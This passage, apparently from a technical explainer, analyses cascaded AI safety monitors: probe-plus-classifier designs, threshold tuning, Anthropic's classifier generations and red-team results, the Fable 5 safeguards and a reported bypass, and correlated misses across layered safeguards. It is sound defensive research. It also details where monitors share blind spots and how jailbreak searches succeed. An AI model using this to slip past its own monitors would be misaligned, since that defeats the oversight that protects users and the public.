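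McKenzie and colleagues had better results with uncertain cases. Their monitors were meant to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored every conversation. A language model then scored the conversations closest to the median, and their final score was the average of the two.

With this method, an eight-billion-parameter monitor achieved about the same AUROC reading 40% of the conversations as it did reading all of them. When the monitor was better than the probe, the cascade typically matched the monitor's performance with a third to a half of the compute. A one-billion-parameter monitor improved the combined result even though it was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did at least as well alone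 as it did combined with the probe.

Centring the band on the median score works only because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the groups. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the median exchange is ordinary. The same rule would then send ordinary conversations to the language model and leave the most suspicious ones to the probe. McKenzie and colleagues advise against this routing in deployment. A live system should centre the band on the score the operator would otherwise use as the cutoff.

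### Setting the thresholds together

The thresholds in a cascade depend on each other. If the first stage escalates more, the second stage receives more harmless exchanges and needs a higher threshold for refusing to keep false refusals constant. The table shows this for the invented traffic, with false refusals held at 0.1% of harmless exchanges.

| Harmless exchanges the probe escalates | Share of those the judge refuses | Overall recall |
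|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 75% |
| 5% | 2% | 89% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 40% | 0.25% | 88% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 82% |

Recall rises at first because the probe misses less, then falls because the judge has to become so strict about flagging that it clears more of the harmful exchanges. Beyond about 20%, the operator pays for more computing and catches less harm. This could be one reason sending more prompts to the language model made the Gemini cascade worse.

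A builder can find the best combination on labelled exchanges that neither monitor saw in training:

1. Run both monitors on every exchange, including those the first stage would pass, and store the scores.
2. For each possible first-stage threshold, select the exchanges that would go on and find the lowest second-stage threshold that keeps total false refusals within the limit.
3. Calculate the recall and the cost of each pair, using the escalation rate expected in real traffic.
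4. Discard the pairs that cost too much or take too long, and choose the one with the highest recall.
5. Measure the chosen pair again on fresh data, because the best of many pairs usually owes some of its lead to luck.

The second step automatically accounts for dependence between the monitors. A judge often flags the same harmless exchanges that a probe does, so its false-positive rate can be much higher on escalated cases than on ordinary traffic. Setting each threshold separately would not account for this. The procedure is simpler for score averaging because there is only one threshold, but the builder should fit the weights and set the threshold on different data.

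The test sets have to be large. If a builder finds ten false refusals among 10,000 harmless exchanges, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 exchanges at the same measured rate, it narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%. Recall is also hard to measure, because harmful examples are scarce. Catching 91 out of 100 is compatible with a true recall of about 84% to 96%.

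The builder also has to set the band for each task. GuardChain's best threshold for toxic language was 0.15 instead of 0.5. A band of 0.15 on either side of that threshold covered almost the whole range of scores in use, so 99.5% of the toxicity samples went to the last stage.

Some methods add a statistical guarantee. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) chooses the settings of a cascade from a probe to a larger model on one held-out dataset and certifies them on another. The operator can either limit calls to the larger model and get the best safety within that limit, or set a safety target and minimise the calls. The method decides on each input as it arrives. A rule that first ranks a whole batch of inputs, like the one McKenzie and colleagues tested, cannot do this unless it estimates the ranking from recent traffic. Other researchers have used the Neyman-Pearson lemma to choose which monitors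 to run under a fixed budget.

These guarantees depend on careful calibration at every stage. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tested cascades of language-model judges in which each judge passed a case on unless its confidence exceeded a calibrated threshold. The promised error limit was meant to hold at least 90% of the time. It held 91% to 95% of the time with a two-step calibration for each judge, but only 64% to 76% with a simpler one-step version, and adding more judges did not solve the problem.

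Even a valid guarantee covers only traffic that resembles the calibration data. Attackers have an incentive to send different traffic, and an update to the main model can shift the probe's scores. A shift in the first stage changes which exchanges reach the judge and how many, so the operator has to reset the thresholds together, even if the judge has not changed.

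## A worked example: Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published the compute use, refusal rate and red-team results of four successive designs for stopping its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes all four.

The classifiers get their name from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model writes training examples based on these rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those examples. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

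According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and refused an additional 0.38% of traffic. The first row below is a later implementation of that version, with its cost set to 100.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
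|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then an average of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last column comes from paid red-teaming. Participants received eight questions about these weapons and looked for one technique that would get detailed answers to all of them. Top rewards were $25,000 to $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A technique that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that worked on all eight counted as a universal jailbreak.

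### Reading the question and the answer together

In the first design, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 read the prompt, and an even smaller model read the answer as it streamed out. Neither read the whole exchange, so they could miss the disguised requests and coded answers mentioned earlier.

Such disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An operator can't rely on this drop for protection, because the gap between the two results suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

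The second design replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. The KV cache lets it check each new batch without reprocessing the earlier text. The researchers used their existing input classifier, which already worked well on full exchanges, instead of training a new model.

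The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half, but the compute required rose by 50% because a Haiku-sized model now had to read every answer. Refusals also fell by about half. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain why, but it was possibly because the first design had two classifiers that could each block an exchange. The researchers set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If they did this for each classifier separately, the pair could have refused up to twice as many conversations as the single exchange classifier.

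### Adding a smaller first stage

The third design was meant to bring the cost down. A small exchange classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the first stage's share of the total is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+0.1\times 1}=\frac{0.333}{0.433}\approx 77\%$$

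This matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the compute therefore went to the first-stage model, which was supposed to use little but had to read all the traffic. Even a perfect first stage that escalated almost nothing would have saved less than a quarter of the remaining compute.

The system used 5.4 times less compute than the old exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for the smaller part of that reduction. The new second-stage classifier, with more efficient software, already used about three times less compute when it read everything, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The figures in the formula give a factor of 1/0.433, or 2.3, so the real system probably had some overhead that the formula leaves out.

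The vulnerability rate stayed about the same. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

The obvious next step was to replace the compute-heavy first stage with a linear probe. The training data has only one label for each whole exchange. As with other streaming monitors, copying that label to every token would train the probe to score harmless openings as partly harmful.

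Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training. The first is to smooth the scores. Let *z* be the probe's raw score at a token, before the function σ turns it into a probability. The probe averages the latest 16 raw scores:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 10 and the 15 before it each score −4, the average is about −3.1, which corresponds to a probability of 4%. Without smoothing, that token alone would give a probability above 99.99% and could stop the answer.

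The other change is to weight the tokens by how harmful they look to the probe. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}$$

Here *y* is the label of the exchange. The penalty ℓ is −log *p* for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, where *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers used τ = 1. The table shows the effect on two invented answers, each with smoothed scores at five points.

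| Answer | Smoothed scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a harmless opening | −4, −4, −4, 2, 3 | 2.45 | 0.08 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | −4, −4, −4, −4, 2 | 0.44 | 2.11 |

In the first answer, the probe correctly gives low scores to the opening and high scores once the harm begins. With equal weights, nearly all of the loss comes from the three opening scores, so training would push them up. The new weighting gives them almost no weight. In the harmless answer, the false alarm gets 99% of the weight, and the loss is nearly five times as large as with equal weights. This suits a streaming monitor, since one false alarm is enough to interrupt the answer.

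If the probe gives low scores throughout a harmful answer, the weights still add up to 1. The highest of these scores gets the most weight, so training starts with the part of the answer that looks most suspicious to the probe.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more. The probe that read every layer of the model let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that read fewer layers did worse.

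By this measure, the probe was better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as good as the one based on Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

The probe may do somewhat worse in use than it did in these tests. An attack counted as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point, even if the model had already written something harmful. The researchers also cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the tests didn't cover the very long prompts that caused trouble for Google DeepMind's probes.

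### The production version

In the fourth design, the probe reads every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score is a weighted average of the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75. With a cutoff of 0, the system would block this exchange even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. In the third design, by contrast, the second stage could simply overrule the first.

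During a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The second stage accounted for 23% of the cascade's compute of 27.8, or about 6.4, when it read 10% of traffic. At 5.5% of traffic, the same classifier would use about 3.5, which is the reported figure for the whole production system, so the probe adds almost no compute.

So the fourth design uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade, mainly because it no longer has the compute-heavy first stage. It uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the first design. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

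Cunningham and colleagues also report a hundredfold reduction in compute on their test data, compared with running the small classifier on every exchange. Since the second stage uses nearly all the compute, this implies that only about 1% of test exchanges were escalated. In production, 5.5% were escalated, which corresponds to a reduction of about 18 times and is a better guide for someone planning a similar system.

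The average of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. It also did better than an average of the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute, probably because the probe adds different information. On jailbreak attempts, the Haiku-based classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the other classifier's. The probe was trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from its input. The lower correlation is encouraging, but it does not show how often both monitors miss the same attack.

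The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same test data they used to report results. This normally makes a combination look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights were already close to the best choice for the probe and the classifier, and a single weight leaves little room for overfitting. A builder should still choose the weight on separate data.

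### Are the later designs really harder to break?

The vulnerability rates in the first table suggest steady progress, but they are based on only 21 vulnerabilities. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | 95% interval per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
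| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, a split of 13 to 1, or one even more favourable to the last design, would still occur about 15% of the time, because red-teamers sent it far fewer queries. The last design may well be better, but these counts can't establish that.

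The three later designs all read the question and the answer together, so they can be grouped, which makes the evidence stronger. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these designs, less than half the rate of the first design. A difference this large in their favour would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The results show no sign of a difference among the three. If they all had the same rate, the expected counts would be 1.8, 4.6 and 1.6, close to the actual counts of 2, 5 and 1.

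The exchange classifier probably made the system harder to break, and the next two designs appear to have greatly reduced the compute it needed without an obvious loss of protection. Anthropic would need more than seven million queries against each system to detect a real difference as large as the one reported between the cascade and the production version.

The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first system to Opus 4 in the second and third and Sonnet 4.5 in the fourth. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. From the third design onwards, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading lists, and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the later designs may be better than their rates suggest.

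The number of queries counted depends partly on the system being tested. The researchers counted only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. A stricter classifier would therefore bring more participants into the count and lower the rate. Queries are also not independent, because one skilled person may send thousands while working on a single technique.

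The reduction in refusals also depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05%. The drop is 32% compared with the newer implementation in the first table, which refused 0.073% of queries. Compared with the cascade, refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.05%. Traffic is large enough that this rise is unlikely to be random noise, but the systems ran at different times and on different models, so users may have asked different things.

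Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all production queries that the system refused, which includes correct refusals. The false-positive rate is therefore lower, though probably not by much if harmful requests are rare.

### The same two stages in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names: Claude Mythos 5, which went to selected partners without some of the safeguards, and Claude Fable 5, which was for everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a defence against cyberattacks that closely follows the production version above. A probe reads the activations on all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a trained language model. The system then uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation.

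For training, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about hacking and changed them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then repeatedly added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. The card doesn't give the escalation rate or the weights for this version.

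The biggest change is what happens after a flag. In Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In the main developer API, the system blocks the request by default and returns the reason, but developers can choose to have the older model answer automatically.

A false alarm does less damage under this arrangement because the user still gets a useful answer, so Anthropic could cover whole subject areas. At launch the classifiers responded to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. The system card also lists work on building frontier language models. Anthropic reported that a fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and Anthropic deliberately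 let the classifiers catch many harmless ones.

The fallback protects people only if the older model is less dangerous. On a cybersecurity test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the older model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. But a user who gets past the classifiers reaches the full abilities of Mythos 5, so a miss is more dangerous than it was with earlier models.

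One result in the system card shows why timing matters for agents. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, a recall of over 99%. But the first flag came after 27 turns on average, and the card has no data on how much useful progress the model had made by then. Evaluations of monitors for agents should measure that progress as well as the share of runs eventually flagged.

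### How well Fable's safeguards held up

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be unbreakable. Its stated expectation was that they would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The tests in the June card are broadly in line with this:

- In a public contest against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on a single task.
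- A private contest on Fable 5 itself had 2,000 submissions and no successes.
- An automated attacker, which could go back and try again after each block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. With their own default safeguards, Opus 4.7 completed 73% and Opus 4.8 completed 57%.
- Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days they sometimes got several harmful steps of an agent's task, but not complete long tasks reliably.

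The private contest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even with no successes in 2,000 submissions, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 670 at 95% confidence. Participants in the contests also had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, which real attackers might be able to do. The institute's result deserves more weight because its testers found a way in, although its tests were still under way when the model was released.

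A more public failure followed within days, when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. The bypass appears to have given attackers little that was new, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the exploit code.

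Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of recall on new ones.

Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a safety margin. The idea is that a jailbreak has to shift a harmful request's score a long way before the request gets through. A small shift only unblocks requests near the boundary, which are mostly harmless. In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity work into four groups, to show where the classifiers should draw the line:

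| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
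| Harmless | Debugging and fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from some false alarms |

A professional penetration tester often differs from a criminal only in having the owner's permission, and there may be no sign of that permission in the text or the activations. Better training cannot solve this part of the problem, so Anthropic gives vetted users access to models with looser safeguards.

### Narrowing the safeguards

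The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of affected questions as "sometimes comically" broad. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

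Questions about lab results or symptoms now rarely trigger a fallback, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do, and go to Claude Opus 5, a newer fallback model. Much of the original problem therefore came from the rules Anthropic had given the classifier. Changing the threshold alone would have let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but gives no recall figures from before and after the change.

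Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, describes the same two stages for cybersecurity, but the probe now escalates "cyber related" traffic, where the June card used the word "suspicious". If the new wording reflects a real change, the first stage now filters more by topic. This makes it harder to fool with a polite or professional-sounding request, but sends more harmless traffic to the second stage.

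Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need to analyze. It blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. It was about as robust as Fable 5 against an updated version of the automated attacker. It still falls back to Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity.

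The classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of harmful hacking requests, so that test can no longer show whether a future version is better. For a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic took examples from traffic flagged by its monitoring probes. This is a practical way to find rare cases, but the test excludes any request the probes missed. If those probes resemble the ones in the first stage, the measured recall will be too high.

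External testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and didn't obtain a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, of which Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and the other ten consisted of requests that its policy allows individually. A classifier that correctly applies the policy to each request would not stop those ten, so protection has to come from checks on the wider pattern of use. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable-class models for 30 days partly for this purpose, and it also uses the self-assessment method described earlier.

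Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) keeps the division between a public model with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and a less restricted model for approved organisations.

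## Measuring whether monitors miss the same inputs

Combining two good monitors helps little if they miss the same harmful exchanges. To measure this overlap, an operator has to run both monitors on the same harmful exchanges and count the ones both miss. Correlations between scores, like those Anthropic reported for its probe and classifiers, aren't enough, because the exchanges that get through are the ones that score below both thresholds.

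### From two miss rates to a joint miss rate

Let *M*₁ be 1 when the first monitor misses a harmful exchange and 0 when it catches it, and define *M*₂ the same way for the second. Their averages are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *M*₁*M*₂ is 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate *p*₁₂.

Phi is the correlation between *M*₁ and *M*₂, which means their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is *p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂. A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore

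$$\varphi=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

and, solving for the joint miss rate,

$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If phi is 0, the misses are independent and the monitors jointly miss 1%. If phi is 0.5, they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. In a test with 1,000 harmful exchanges, the counts would look like this:

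| | Second monitor catches | Second monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor catches | 855 | 45 |
| First monitor misses | 45 | 55 |

Under a veto rule, 55 harmful exchanges get through, compared with 10 if the monitors' errors were independent. The second monitor is still useful, since it catches 45 of the 100 exchanges that the first one misses.

Shared misses reduce failures, instead of increasing them, in a cascade that refuses only when both monitors flag. Such a cascade fails whenever either monitor misses, which happens in 145 cases here and would happen in 190 if the misses were independent. The same formula works for false alarms. Under a veto rule, overlapping false alarms reduce the total number of harmless exchanges refused.

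Phi is easy to misread when one monitor is much better than the other. If *p*₁ is the smaller miss rate, phi cannot exceed

$$\varphi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

When two monitors have miss rates of 1% and 20%, phi can be at most 0.2. A phi of 0.2, though seemingly low, would therefore mean that the weaker monitor misses everything the better one misses and adds nothing under a veto rule.

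In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured shared misses on 1,119 examples of actions an AI agent might take, 560 of which a monitor should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation (phi) of about 0.43 between their misses, even though nobody was trying to fool them.

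Yang also converts joint misses into an equivalent number of independent monitors. If *g* is the geometric mean of the miss rates, the number is

$$n=\frac{\ln p_{12}}{\ln g}$$

The two judges together were equivalent to 1.32 independent monitors. The pair in the table above would be equivalent to 1.26. This number is also easy to misread when miss rates differ. The pair with miss rates of 1% and 20% would score 1.48 even if their misses overlapped completely, so Yang reports the lowest possible value next to each result.

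With three or more monitors, the phi values for the pairs don't determine how often all of them miss the same input. If three monitors each miss 10% and every pair jointly misses 1%, all three could jointly miss anything from 0% to 1%, whereas full independence would give 0.1%. The operator therefore has to count the inputs that all the monitors miss.

### Why separately built systems fail together

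Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with redundant software. They planned to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and choose the output by vote. If the versions failed independently, the combined system would be extremely reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program fails on input *x*. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

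$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above that level.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But the chance that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

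The effect can be much larger for monitors. Suppose 90% of harmful exchanges are easy to detect and 10% are hard, and each of two monitors misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both monitors miss the same exchange 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall, and phi is 0.25. This can happen even if the monitors don't share a design or any training data.

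Two different monitors may also find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the theory to pairs of intrusion detectors, which look for attacks on computer systems. If θ₁(*x*) and θ₂(*x*) are the chances that each detector misses attack *x*, and their errors on any particular attack are independent, then

$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

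The covariance can be negative, in which case the two detectors jointly miss fewer attacks than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, and the detectors' misses are independent within each type. If the first detector misses 2% of type A and 18% of type B, and the second misses 18% of type A and 2% of type B, each misses 10% overall but they jointly miss only 0.36%. If both miss 2% of type A and 18% of type B, each still misses 10% overall but they jointly miss 1.64%, so the overall miss rates alone can't distinguish the two pairs.

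Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring misses separately for each type of attack. Two monitors together cannot miss more attacks of a given type than the better one misses alone, even if their misses within that type are not independent. In the first example, the joint miss rate is therefore at most 2%.

Monitors that read different signals may not fail independently either. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) discuss a nuclear reactor with two protection systems, one reading temperature and the other pressure. They consider this a good way to seek reliability, but some situations may be hard for the designers of both systems. Similarly, a probe that reads activations and a judge that reads text may both miss a well-disguised request.

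An experiment had already shown that separately written programs fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from one specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 versions on a million random tests.

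Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The paper's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. The programs were short and the task was unusual, so other programs may not show an excess of the same size.

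*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in programs written by AI agents, with 429 shared failures in a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the theory to an AI system that writes software and another that checks it. It argues that the two systems may find the same inputs hard and may also share the assumptions that make those inputs hard.

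*Builder, Defender, Breaker* measures overlap with a coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 if monitors fail independently and higher if they fail together more often than that. Such ratios are hard to compare between pairs of monitors because the maximum possible ratio depends on how often each monitor misses. Observed joint misses can be at most ten times the number expected under independence if both monitors miss 10% of inputs, but only twice that number if both miss 50%.

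### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether safeguards around language models fail on the same inputs when someone is trying to defeat them. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and repeated the tests with Llama-2-7B, both open models from 2023. They focused on Vicuna because it is weakly protected, and failures can be compared only if some attacks succeed.

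The test used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request, an automated search looked for an input that would get a harmful answer past the safeguard. The researchers ran each search three times from different random starting points, and a language model graded the answers. They also ran a different automated search that tried only about a thirtieth as many inputs.

Five of the safeguards are monitors in the usual sense, and the other two change how the model answers. The researchers set the threshold of each scoring monitor to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for Vicuna. The 800 shared inputs are the final ones from the main search against each safeguard and the unprotected model.

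| Safeguard | Main search succeeded | Second search succeeded | Blocked, of 800 shared inputs | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 0 | 8% |
| Filter for text the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 0 | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 7 | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 21% | 0 | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 30 | 26% |
| Instruction reminding the model to refuse | 75% | 7% | Cannot block | 39% |
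| Vote over slightly altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | Cannot block | 20% |
| Guard model with eight billion parameters | 3% | 19% | 786 | 26% |

Only the guard model blocked most of the inputs from the main search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the inputs designed to evade it.

### The same behaviour, the same input or the whole stack

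Suppose a search finds one wording of a request that gets past a filter and another wording that gets past the guard model. Both safeguards have failed on the same behaviour. But if the guard model catches the first wording and the filter catches the second, a stack containing both stops both attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measure three quantities:

| What they measure | Inputs | What the result tells an operator |
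|---|---|---|
| Shared behaviours | A separate search against each safeguard | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful content past each one |
| Shared failures | Every safeguard receives the same inputs | Whether two safeguards miss the same input |
| Failure of the stack | A search against all the safeguards together | How often an attacker defeats the deployed system |

The formula for the joint miss rate covers only failures of both safeguards on the same input, so it does not apply to results from separate searches. Applying it to them is an easy mistake to make. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work described separately attacked safeguards as failing on the same inputs.

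#### Shared behaviours

For the 15 pairs without the guard model, phi between the behaviours that got through was 0.49 to 0.65. As a control, three runs of the main search against the unprotected model agreed about as closely, with a phi of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56 between pairs of runs, or 0.62 on average. Those runs had no safeguard, so their agreement must have come from the behaviours, the model, the search and the grading. The similar values for the 15 pairs are therefore not strong evidence of common weaknesses.

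Five of the 15 pairs had a phi above 0.62, but none exceeded it by more than 0.026. The 95% intervals for individual pairs were typically 0.34 wide, so the experiment cannot distinguish any pair of safeguards from two runs against no safeguard.

The main reason is that some behaviours are much easier to get from the model than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated this effect with the model

$$\log\frac{P_{d,i}}{1-P_{d,i}}=\alpha_d+u_i$$

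Here *P* is the probability that a search against safeguard *d* succeeds on behaviour *i*, α depends on the safeguard, and *u* measures how easy the behaviour is to elicit. The statistical model predicts an average phi of 0.49 for the 15 pairs if this ease is all the safeguards have in common, compared with an observed average of 0.585. A simpler adjustment, which controls for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, reduced the observed average to 0.17.

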